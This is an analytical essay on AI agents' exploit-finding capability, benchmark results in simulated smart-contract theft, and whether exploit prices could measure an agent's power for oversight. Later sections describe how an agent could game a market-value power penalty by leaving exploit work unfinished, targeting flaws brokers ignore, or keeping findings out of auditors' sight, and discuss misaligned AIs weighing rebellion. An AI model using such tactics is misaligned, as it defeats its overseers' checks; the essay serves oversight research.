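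The models date from early 2025, so their detection rates are out of date. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, has similar tasks for smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 serious flaws drawn from security audits. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that, at launch, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.6%.

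There are reasons to discount those scores somewhat. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" can't be exploited in practice. Any measure that awards dollars according to a reviewer's label will also award them for mislabelled flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that detection results were unstable, and that about 36 of the 40 audited projects predate August 2025, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

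### Simulated theft

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, which Anthropic published in December 2025, around smart contracts because a flaw in a contract that holds money can be priced by how much an attacker can steal. They argue that pricing ordinary software flaws requires speculation about who uses the software and what a repair would cost. They therefore rejected bounties as a measure of a flaw's value and ran every attack on a private copy of the blockchain, where nobody loses money.

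The benchmark contains 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has 60 minutes to find the flaw and write an exploit that increases its own balance. Ten models, with eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Many of these attacks were public before the models' training data ended, so that total may partly reflect memory of known attacks. On contracts exploited after the training data ended, the best three models succeeded 19 times and took at most $4.6 million.

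Two flaws accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 contracts for $3.7 million, of which about $3.5 million came from one contract, FPC. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between revenue and the complexity of the exploit. Revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time, so a score in stolen funds largely measures the victims' wealth.

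Still, the dollar score reflects a skill that a count of successes misses. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited FPC, but GPT-5 took only $1.12 million. Opus 4.5 took more because it went on to look for every other place where the same flaw applied. Both agents would probably have earned the same bounty for reporting the flaw.

The benchmark can't show whether such attacks are profitable, since every contract in it is known to have a flaw. So in October 2025 Xiao and colleagues ran two agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. Each agent found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 over all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so its simulated profit averaged $109 per flaw.

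The October values of those two flaws were soon out of date. One was worth about $2,500 in October but would have brought nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was at stake. An anonymous volunteer later rescued the funds before an attacker could take them. An attacker found the other flaw independently, four days after the agents did, and took about $1,000.

### The 2026 successors

In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, replaced the old contracts with 12 that attackers had exploited since January, after every tested model's training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. Only Anthropic's models took part, so the result doesn't establish a lead over other companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5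 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Claude Mythos 5 has since improved slightly on the Preview, and Anthropic rates the later Claude Mythos 5.1 at or above Mythos 5.

The totals of $4.6 million and $35 million come from different contracts holding different sums, so the increase does not mean that ability grew sevenfold. Xiao and colleagues found that revenue doubled every 1.3 months, and Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5. These growth rates also call for caution, because when one or two rich contracts supply most of the money, a model that exploits one more of them can double its total.

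The largest successor, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), comes from outside the AI companies. It assembled 541 past attacks on nine blockchains and used 200 of them to test exploitation. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case, and Claude Opus 4.7 took $45.5 million at $4.45. Attacks in the full set brought the real attackers a median of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million, so here too a few huge cases can dominate a total. *CyberChainBench* also reports each agent's average share of what the real attacker took, capped at 100% per case. This measure gives small and rich contracts equal weight.

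For exploitation, the agents were told which function was flawed and what type of flaw it had. Running GPT-5.5 on the 200 cases cost about $478, and each dollar spent brought in roughly $120,000. In the 2025 scan of live contracts, where GPT-5 had to search for flaws itself, each dollar brought in $1.06. GPT-5.5 is a better model, but most of the difference must come from not having to search and from being told that a flaw existed.

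### A lower bound for software that holds no money

Xiao and colleagues call their $4.6 million figure "a concrete lower bound" on the economic harm that such capabilities could enable. They reason that attacks on smart contracts and on ordinary software require similar skills, such as following a program's logic and testing its limits. An agent that can steal from contracts can presumably also do damage elsewhere, which the figure doesn't include.

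This is hard to dispute as a claim about total harm, because the harm an agent could do everywhere must be at least the harm it could do to contracts. But it is a bound on what agents could have stolen, which is more than the harm they would have added. Real attackers emptied these contracts anyway, so an agent that got there first would mostly have changed who had the money.

The bound is much less useful for any one piece of software that holds no money. An attacker might use a flaw in a video player to get into millions of machines, but the flaw scores zero because there is no balance to steal. Zero is a correct lower bound, but a flaw that let somebody shut down a hospital would get the same score. The argument from similar skills doesn't help here, because even if an agent's skill carries over from contracts to browsers, a contract's balance doesn't measure what a browser flaw is worth.

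Lower bounds also cannot rank agents. If one agent could do at least $4 million of harm and another at least $1 million, the second may still be more dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that the money a model can steal from smart contracts can be a misleading measure of its skill at other attacks. Cheng and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a set of 41 patched flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine that awards points for stages of an attack instead of dollars. Mythos Preview reached the highest stage, full control of the engine's process, on 21 flaws. No other model reached that stage on the standard setup. On smart contracts, its lead over its nearest rival in stolen funds was only 75%. The two skills seem related, since Mythos Preview came first on both tests, but nobody could have predicted the size of its lead in browser attacks from its lead in stolen funds.

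Researchers built a second benchmark, ExploitGym, from 898 patched flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. This software holds no money, and the benchmark again counts successes instead of dollars. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws as intended, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

### What it costs a model to find a flaw

Replacement cost applies to any software, whether or not it holds money. The earlier estimate for people was 200,000 to 600,000 dollars in labour to develop an exploit against a widely used product. The figures for AI models are far lower, but they usually cover less than a finished exploit.

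Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. There are at least three ways to put a cost on the old flaw:

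- The run that found it cost under $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, as Carlini and colleagues say themselves.
- *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* divides the whole $20,000 by 24 to 48 findings, which gives at most $417 to $833 each. This is the cost of an average finding, and some of the findings may be minor.
- Somebody who needed this particular flaw, or one as serious, might have to pay for the whole search. That could cost the full $20,000.

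The last of these is usually the most relevant to measuring power, because an average flaw doesn't make up for a serious one that the agent loses.

A similar search of FFmpeg, a video-processing program that researchers have tested heavily for years, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found several important flaws. The one described in most detail would be difficult to turn into a working exploit.

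Building the exploit is a separate expense. In half a day and for under $1,000, Mythos Preview turned a published Linux flaw into an exploit that gives a user full control of a machine. Exploits for published flaws, known as n-day exploits, sold for $150 to $8,000 in the Russian criminal market that Allodi studied, so a model can now produce them for about what criminals used to pay.

Costs also fall quickly from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox, which cost about $4,000 in total, and succeeded twice, or once per $2,000. These exploits worked only in a test version of the browser with some of its defences removed. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. At the same total cost, that would be about $22 per success, though the newer model may well have cost more to run.

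Academic papers report even smaller sums for easier tasks. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average of about 8 cents in model fees per successful exploit for JavaScript packages. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same ten tasks, each to find a flaw in a real program and make the program crash. One agent succeeded on all ten for $8.58, or 86 cents per success. Another, running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded on five for $49.34, or almost $10 per success. This more than elevenfold difference comes entirely from the software around the model or from luck. Neither figure includes the cost of searching in the wrong place, because every program was known to contain a flaw and the agents were told where input enters it.

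Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracks several models' attempts to find one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An early attempt failed after 25 hours and $350. In July 2026 a model found the flaw for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and it chose a flaw it already knew about.

Other evidence also points to falling costs, but at a slower rate than Xint's figures. Xiao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for a successful contract exploit fell by about 22% with each new generation of Claude models, or roughly every two months. At that rate, a search that cost $43 in July would have cost about $34 in September, eight times the cost Xint reports. The cost of finding one flaw can drop very suddenly once a model is good enough to spot it, while an average over many flaws will fall more slowly. The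 $350 bought nothing, so it shows only that the replacement cost for that model was probably higher.

None of these figures gives the replacement cost of a silent, reliable exploit chain for a current iPhone, for which Crowdfense will pay $5 million to $7 million. A crash in OpenBSD or a crude exploit for a weakened browser falls far short of such a chain. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview joined up to four vulnerabilities into working exploits and that it found and exploited flaws in every major browser, but they don't say what those chains cost.

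### From discovery to repair

The paper that worked out the $417 to $833 uses "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. Its central argument is that discovery is becoming cheap, so that the scarce good is now the capacity to check and repair what the models find. The paper divides the cost of a search for flaws into five parts:

C = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of generating reports, C_V of checking them, C_I of proving that a flaw matters, C_R of preparing a fix with tests, and C_T of the maker's own review and release. Language models have cut C_G the most. If a model produces N reports and a share π of them are real vulnerabilities, each confirmed vulnerability costs

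(C_G + C_V) / (N × π)

so a flood of cheap reports with a low π can be more expensive overall than a few good ones.

Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bug reports from Opus 4.6, and 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 were genuine, and both statements can be true because most bugs don't weaken security. If an expert needs half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all of them costs $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. The hours and wages are the paper's assumptions and are meant only as a rough guide.

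Under the same assumptions, the cost of checking reports could exceed the best agent's profit on BountyBench. That agent found five flaws and made $3,597 after token costs. At Firefox's ratio of reports to confirmed vulnerabilities, confirming five would take about 25 reports, which would cost roughly $1,300 to $12,800 to check. Zhang and colleagues could leave out this cost because their software did the checking.

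There is good evidence that repair is falling behind discovery. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had people check the reports before sending them. With paid staff and its own testing system, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers without these resources.

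The evidence on whether AI agents can also do the repairs is mixed. BountyBench suggests that they can, since its best agents fixed 90% of the flaws but found at most 12.5%. In CyberChainBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% on exploitation and only 23.4% on patches. Huang and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a patch has to stop the original attack and still let past legitimate transactions go through. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but half of those also broke something that worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks but passed the full test in only 1.1% of cases, so nearly all its patches also blocked legitimate transactions. Maintainers have to fix flaws while keeping everything else working, and the bugonomics paper predicts that this labour will stay scarce.

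If the paper is right, bounty money should shift from finding vulnerabilities towards fixing them. The repair bounties in BountyBench averaged only about a quarter of what finders received, which made sense when finding was harder than fixing. According to the paper, broker prices probably won't collapse in the same way, because buyers of exploit chains pay for reliability, stealth and exclusivity as well as discovery. The paper acknowledges that its evidence comes mostly from well-funded organisations with reasons to publish their successes, and that failed searches rarely become public.

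The shift matters less to attackers, who don't need to repair anything. Slow repairs even help them, because a known flaw stays useful for longer. So the cost of replacing one flaw with another can fall to a few hundred dollars, while the access a flaw gives lasts as long as before.

### Two agents and three scores

In CyberChainBench, the ranking of two agents, one running GPT-5.4 and the other DeepSeek V4 Pro, depends on the unit used to score them. On average, GPT-5.4 took 43% of what the real attacker had taken from each contract and DeepSeek took 37%. The bounty row is calculated as if every contract's owner pays $10,000 for a full exploit and proportionately less for a partial one.

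| Unit | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties at $10,000 per contract | $860,000 | $740,000 |
| Simulated stolen funds | $25.3 million | $44.7 million |
| Cost of running the same agent again | $654 | $74 |

GPT-5.4 is 16% ahead in bounties, because it did slightly better on the typical contract. DeepSeek is 77% ahead in stolen funds, presumably because it succeeded on some of the contracts that held the most money. GPT-5.4 leads again in replacement cost, by a factor of nearly nine, if each agent's exploits are valued at what it would cost to produce them again with that same agent.

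That last lead comes mostly from token prices. DeepSeek processed more text per case than GPT-5.4 and still cost about a ninth as much. Anyone who had lost GPT-5.4's exploits could run DeepSeek on all 200 contracts for $74, then pay for GPT-5.4 only where DeepSeek had failed. A fair replacement cost is based on the cheapest agent that can do the job, so GPT-5.4's score would fall whenever somebody released a cheaper model that could write the same exploits.

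## Can prices convert vulnerability knowledge into a measure of power?

When somebody releases a cheaper model, the replacement cost of an agent's exploits falls, although the exploits still give access to the same machines. A monetary proxy for power that includes exploits needs a rate for converting knowledge of a flaw into a sum of money, just as adding euros to dollars requires an exchange rate.

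### What an exchange rate needs

An exchange rate needs interchangeable units, conversion in both directions at nearly the same price, and a market deep enough that a single client's sale does not move the rate. Euros and dollars meet these conditions, so an accountant can add a client's euros to her dollars.

Vulnerability knowledge has no standard unit. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) calls each exploit a "bespoke artifact" and notes that its reach depends on how many people run the software. An exploit for a program on half of all reachable machines exposes half of them, while one for a program with a 0.1% share exposes almost none. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* criticizes public debate for treating counts of candidate reports, confirmed vulnerabilities and exploit chains as economically equivalent. Brokers' price lists come closest to defining a unit because they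 name categories, such as an iPhone exploit chain that needs no click. But two chains in that category may differ in how long they will keep working and how many other people have them.

Converting money into a vulnerability and back again is worse. In the case the former White House official described, a researcher would get 100,000 dollars for a bug and the final customer would pay at least 750,000. Someone who bought at 750,000 dollars and sold at 100,000 would lose 87% of the money. Many holders can't trade at all, since brokers choose their customers and sellers need contacts.

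A seller also keeps the knowledge after selling it. Someone who sells a non-exclusive Flash exploit for $40,000 has the cash and still has an exploit that the next customer might buy for the same price. The sale has nearly doubled the total value of what the seller holds, whereas exchanging euros for dollars would leave that total unchanged.

The market is also shallow. Google's bounty programmes paid out a record of more than 17 million dollars in 2025, which would buy two or three iPhone chains at Crowdfense's advertised prices. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Claude Mythos Preview found 180 flaws in Firefox 150 that Mozilla rated high-severity. An agent that knew of that many flaws in one product could hardly sell them all at the same price, because buyers need only a few spares and a sudden supply would lead them to expect more.

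Failing these tests doesn't make prices useless. Houses fail them too, and people still count a house in their net worth at an appraiser's estimate. That estimate is usually decent because house sales are public and neighboring houses are similar, but an appraiser of exploits would have little except offers to go on. A house appraisal also only has to predict what a buyer would pay, while an exploit's value in a power score has to track power. The bugonomics paper lists usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and available substitutes among the things that set a price, and none of these is the holder's own ability to act.

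### Power as average success over many goals

The best-known formal definition comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average if somebody picked its goal at random:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in, meaning its whole situation.
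- R is a possible goal, written as a rule that gives every state a score.
- V*(s, R) is the highest total score the agent could collect from s onwards if it pursued R perfectly.
- R(s) is the score for the starting state, which the formula subtracts because the agent did nothing to bring that state about.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a score one step later counts compared with the same score now.
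- The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit for a patient agent.

Suppose each goal gives every state a random score between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever scores 1/2 on average. If it can also move permanently to one other state, it will pick the better of the two, which raises its average score to 2/3. Its power, measured by this average, would rise to 3/4 if an exploit opened a third state and to 4/5 if another opened a fourth, so each new option adds less than the last. An exploit for a state the agent could already reach adds nothing, unless the existing route might fail.

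Turner and colleagues give money as an example of power because it is useful for many goals. In this small world, an agent with enough cash to buy passage to the third state has the same power as one with an exploit that gives access to it. So money tracks power when the options that matter are for sale, the agent is allowed to buy them, and other people honor the purchase.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an economy in which the last of these conditions fails. Nobody trades, and any agent can take everything a weaker one owns. Gans adds an AI that starts with no resources but is stronger than every human. If it always has a use for more, it ends up with everything, so its initial wealth would not have measured its power. An exploit that is sold behaves like goods in an ordinary market, but one used to empty bank accounts is closer to strength in Gans's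 model.

It would be hard to calculate POWER for a real exploit. Somebody would need to model the world with and without it and choose the range of goals, and that choice can decide the answer. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal considered is to be in a dead end, the dead end has the most power. A flaw in one hospital's software matters a great deal for goals that concern that hospital and hardly at all for others, so an average over all goals would give it very little weight. A broker would also pay little for it, so neither POWER nor the price would reflect how much the flaw matters to the hospital's patients.

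In the simplest definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), one position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does and something more. This includes gambles, such as a 60% chance of one outcome and a 40% chance of another. The definition requires no averaging. In the earlier example of two agents with 100 dollars each, the one that also has an exploit chain has more power, and we can tell this without pricing the chain.

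An agent with 100 dollars and an exploit chain might read a minister's messages tonight, while an agent with 5 million dollars and no chain can hire fifty people. Neither can do everything the other can, so this definition doesn't rank them. Tarsney has a looser definition that ranks more cases, but he proves that no goal useful to most agents, including power, can rank every pair of positions. Prices rank every pair, even when the right ranking depends on what the agent wants.

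Information fits his account well. An agent that learns something for free can still do whatever it would have done without it, so free information never reduces its options. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general claim that new options can't lower the best result an agent can achieve if they are free and leave the old ones unchanged. It adds that acquiring real resources takes time and may provoke a response. Exploits aren't quite free to hold in this sense, since thieves target people who have them.

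### How AI safety writers treat money and secrets

Carlsmith lists hacking and financial resources as separate mechanisms by which an AI system might gain power that its designers didn't intend it to have. Hacking can lead to money, computing power, information and control of machinery. He stresses that skill in the abstract matters less than how an attack would fare against the defences of its time. An exploit's contribution to power therefore depends on other people's software, which its holder doesn't control.

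*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a research area called "power aversion". Before an agent starts a task, another model would predict the types and amount of power the task needs. Developers could then penalise the agent for seeking more. This would require a measure of power, but the paper doesn't specify a unit.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 text-based games in which an agent can lie, steal and kill to get ahead, already includes a score for power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu et al., 2025) explains that the score adds up physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. The formula weights all four equally, which assumes an exchange rate between them without justifying it. It leaves out knowledge. The benchmark tracks spying as an ethical violation, so stealing a secret doesn't raise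 an agent's power score.

The omission matters if developers act on the score. In Mujtaba and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to win points had a power score of 164, compared with 100 for an agent choosing at random. Steering the trained agent's choices away from power and unethical acts cut its power score to 96, but it also lost nearly half its points. If developers steered by the power score alone, they would not correct an agent that collected secrets for later.

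Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) comes closest to a monetary proxy. It measures an AI's wealth in dollars, as its net worth plus the present value of the payments it expects. It proposes training AIs to prefer modest, likely payments to long shots, so that people can pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. In the main example, the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and a promise of payment has a 51% chance of being kept. A payment worth about $394 is then enough to dissuade it.

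Suppose this AI finds an exploit that raises its chance of success to 52%. No payment is now enough, because the AI gains so little from extra wealth that it prefers the more likely prize. Its measured wealth hasn't changed, and adding the exploit's market price wouldn't help, since the AI's choices in this model don't depend on how rich it already is. A broker's offer contains no information about the change in the AI's chance of success.

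Neither these writers nor Turner and Tarsney propose valuing an agent's exploits at market prices, so the idea has to be judged on its own merits.

### One ledger, four rules

Written out, the proxy is

M = cash + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …

where each v is the value of one thing the agent knows. There are at least four rules for choosing v. Three of them use the bounty, the broker offer and the replacement cost. The fourth uses the expected loss to others, which is the chance of an attack, times the number of victims, times the loss to each.

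Suppose an agent has 100 dollars in cash and an exploit chain for a current iPhone. It also has half a chain for Android, which gets into a messaging app but can't get out of it. In software that one hospital wrote for its own use, it has found a flaw that could let an attacker shut down the hospital's systems. Finally, it knows of a browser flaw that it reported to the maker last week, which the maker has accepted but not yet patched.

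| Item | Bounty | Broker offer | Replacement cost | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone chain | $2,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Half an Android chain | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hospital flaw | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Reported browser flaw | $50,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total, with cash | $2,150,100 | $5,200,100 | $1,625,100 | $14,000,100 |

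The iPhone chain's first three figures come from Apple's top reward, the lower end of Crowdfense's offer, and 400,000 dollars of labour for each of three exploits. The rest are invented for illustration. The expected losses are based on a 10% chance that somebody uses the iPhone chain on 20,000 people who lose 5,000 dollars each, and a 1% chance of the same losses from the half chain. The hospital figure is based on a 10% chance of a shutdown that costs 20 million dollars, and the browser figure on a 2% chance that 100,000 users lose 500 dollars each.

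The total varies almost ninefold with the rule, and the order of the items changes too.

Under the bounty rule, the entry for the browser flaw records a debt of 50,000 dollars that the maker owes the agent for disclosing the secret. When the maker pays, the accountant has to delete the entry or count the money twice. Until the patch comes out, though, the agent could still attack every copy of the browser, and the 50,000 dollars doesn't measure that ability.

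Under the broker rule the same flaw is worth nothing, since brokers want flaws that the maker doesn't know about. The hospital flaw is probably worth nothing to brokers either, because governments have little use for it. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models the value of an attack to a criminal as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. With one victim, the profit from that victim has to cover the whole cost. If a criminal could extort 50,000 dollars from the hospital and the exploit cost 80,000 to develop, the attack would lose 30,000. If a language model cut the development cost to 5,000, the attack would make 45,000, but the broker's offer would probably still be zero.

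Replacement cost is a good measure of what the agent would lose if somebody deleted its files. An agent that can search cheaply would lose very little. Replacing the hospital exploit, for example, would take 5,000 dollars and perhaps a day. Most of such an agent's power lies in its ability to search, which this ledger doesn't include. Replacement cost also counts wasted effort as power, since the half chain cost twice as much to make as anyone would pay for it.

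Expected loss is the only rule that ranks the hospital flaw above the half chain, which seems to me the right order for deciding what to worry about.

 

But expected loss mixes what an agent can do with what it is likely to do. A careful agent that would never use the iPhone chain has the same access as a criminal with the same chain, but a much lower expected loss. If the accountant leaves out the probabilities, he records 100 million dollars for the iPhone chain, 20 million for the hospital flaw and 50 million for the browser flaw. The half chain is worth nothing until the agent finds the other half, and then it is worth 100 million. These figures are closer to leverage, but they count only financial harm. A spy who secretly reads a minister's messages may change a treaty without causing any financial loss that an accountant could trace.

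### Whether a price is a safe floor for an AI agent

A price might still give a safe minimum if no rule gives the right value, but only when the holder can sell.

An AI agent may be unable to sell a vulnerability, because it would need somewhere to keep the money and a buyer willing to deal with it. Forethought treats the right to make contracts and own property as something people could grant AIs in future. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, controlled by AI agents that would depend on its resources. Without such arrangements, an agent would have to sell through a human accomplice or hide that it was an AI. The cost of selling could then be as high as the price, in which case the market price would set a minimum of zero on what the knowledge is worth to the agent.

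An AI agent that can't sell an exploit still has the access it provides. A human amateur who can't sell an exploit often can't use it either, for lack of an implant, a control system and a target. But an AI agent that can write its own software and already runs inside a company's network may have all three. So the minimum value that a sale price sets for an exploit can disappear in just the case where the exploit gives its holder the most power.

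The accountant could ignore the agent's circumstances and enter the price a well-connected seller would get. That figure no longer reflects the agent's choices, but it can still justify an alarm. If a company inspects any agent whose score passes a million dollars, an agent with the iPhone chain would rightly set off the alarm. If the exploit turned out to be fake or obsolete, the company would have wasted an inspection.

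A score below the million-dollar threshold is much less informative. An agent that held only the hospital flaw would score 100 dollars under the broker rule and pass. The score is only a minimum, and the agent's actual power could be any amount above it, so a low score can't show that an agent is harmless.

A score per agent also depends on what counts as one agent. A company may run a thousand copies of one model with a shared memory. If each copy knows about the iPhone chain, adding up their scores gives 5 billion dollars for access to the same phones. *How to Count AIs* describes deciding where one AI agent ends and another begins as a hard problem.

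### Lowering the score without lowering the danger

Hendrycks and Mazeika's penalty for excess power would go wrong if developers based it on market value. The table shows an agent that starts with the iPhone chain, scored at Crowdfense's price of 5 million dollars. It leaves out the agent's 100 dollars in cash.

| What the agent does | Score afterwards | Who can attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the chain secret | $5 million | The agent |
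| Reports it to Apple and takes the bounty | $2 million | Nobody, once users install the patch |
| Reports it and declines the bounty | $0 | Nobody, once users install the patch |
| Publishes it | $0 | Anyone, until users install the patch |
| Gives a copy to one other agent | About $1.7 million | Both agents |

Publishing the chain has the same effect on the score as reporting it for free, although publishing makes everyone less safe and reporting makes them safer. The paid report, which most people would want the agent to make, gets a heavier penalty than publication. Even sharing the chain with one other agent scores better than the paid report if a non-exclusive copy sells for a third of the exclusive price, as Toropov's Flash exploits did.

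An agent could also avoid the penalty by leaving its work unfinished. Notes on three promising crashes have almost no market price, though a good agent might turn them into an exploit chain within days. Or it could specialise in flaws that no broker buys, like the hospital's.

Using expected loss as the measure avoids the worst of this problem, because publishing a flaw would raise the expected loss. But the developers would then have to estimate the harm from each flaw, and the agent would benefit from persuading them that the harm was small.

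Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a penalty that uses no prices. His method, attainable utility preservation, rewards an agent for its task and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve a set of unrelated goals. It produced cautious behaviour in small simulated worlds even when he generated those goals at random. The method would penalise an agent for acquiring an exploit, because the exploit would make the agent better able to achieve many of the goals. However, it penalises losses of ability as well as gains, so it might also penalise an agent that already had the exploit for reporting it. Nobody knows how to compute the penalty for an agent working on real networks.

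Any such penalty requires the developers to know what the agent has found. They can check its cash with a bank and its permissions in a server's records, but knowledge of a flaw may exist only in the agent's memory or a line of its notes. An auditor could run another copy of the same model on the same software to get some indication of what the agent might know. But searches vary from run to run, and the agent may have found a flaw that the auditor's copy missed.

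### Ways to keep prices in their place

One reply is to treat prices as one signal among others. A rise in what brokers offer for a product is easy to monitor, and it suggests that access to that product has become scarcer or more wanted. A company could then inspect an agent that had found a flaw in the product, without adding the price to a total. This seems sensible, but it doesn't help in the case of the hospital.

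Taking the highest of several values for each item would put the hospital flaw on the ledger at 2 million dollars. But the highest value in every row of this example is the expected loss, so the accountant would be valuing every item by its expected loss. Taking the highest value gives a reliable minimum if all the values are themselves reliable minimums, but if they are guesses, it often selects the most exaggerated one.

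Scoring access instead of price is more promising. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated Linux server and gave them routine jobs. For each job, they defined the minimum resources and permissions required and measured how far the agent exceeded that minimum. For example, an agent asked to create a user who can only read the logs exceeds the minimum if it also gives itself unrestricted administrator rights. In 2,800 tasks with seven models, the corrected rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5% per model. When the researchers told the models to seek power, the test detected it every time.

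This approach compares an agent's permissions with what the job requires, so it needs no exchange rate. But an exploit that the agent hasn't used yet won't appear among its permissions. An auditor would have to list the machines that each known exploit could open and treat them as access the agent already has. The list would then include the hospital's systems, regardless of how a broker valued them. Such lists don't add up to a single number, but some can still be compared. Under Tarsney's simplest definition, if one agent's list contains everything on another's and the two agents are otherwise alike, the first has more power.

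The last reply is to require agents to disclose every flaw promptly, which would stop them from accumulating exploits and leave little stock to value. Forethought suggests paying AIs to find security vulnerabilities, and the risk-averse AIs it describes would accept small payments. Suppose one of them has a 50% chance of selling an exploit chain for 5 million dollars without being caught, and a 95% chance of receiving a promised reward if it discloses. With the risk aversion in Forethought's main example, it would prefer to disclose for any reward above about 75 dollars. No company has shown that it can train an AI to have such preferences, and an ordinary profit-seeking agent would require millions.

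Disclosure also works only if somebody can act on the report. Apple has a security team and can send a patch to every current iPhone, but a hospital that wrote its own software years ago may have nobody left who understands it. If nobody can fix the flaw, the agent could report it within the hour and still be able to shut the hospital down a year later.
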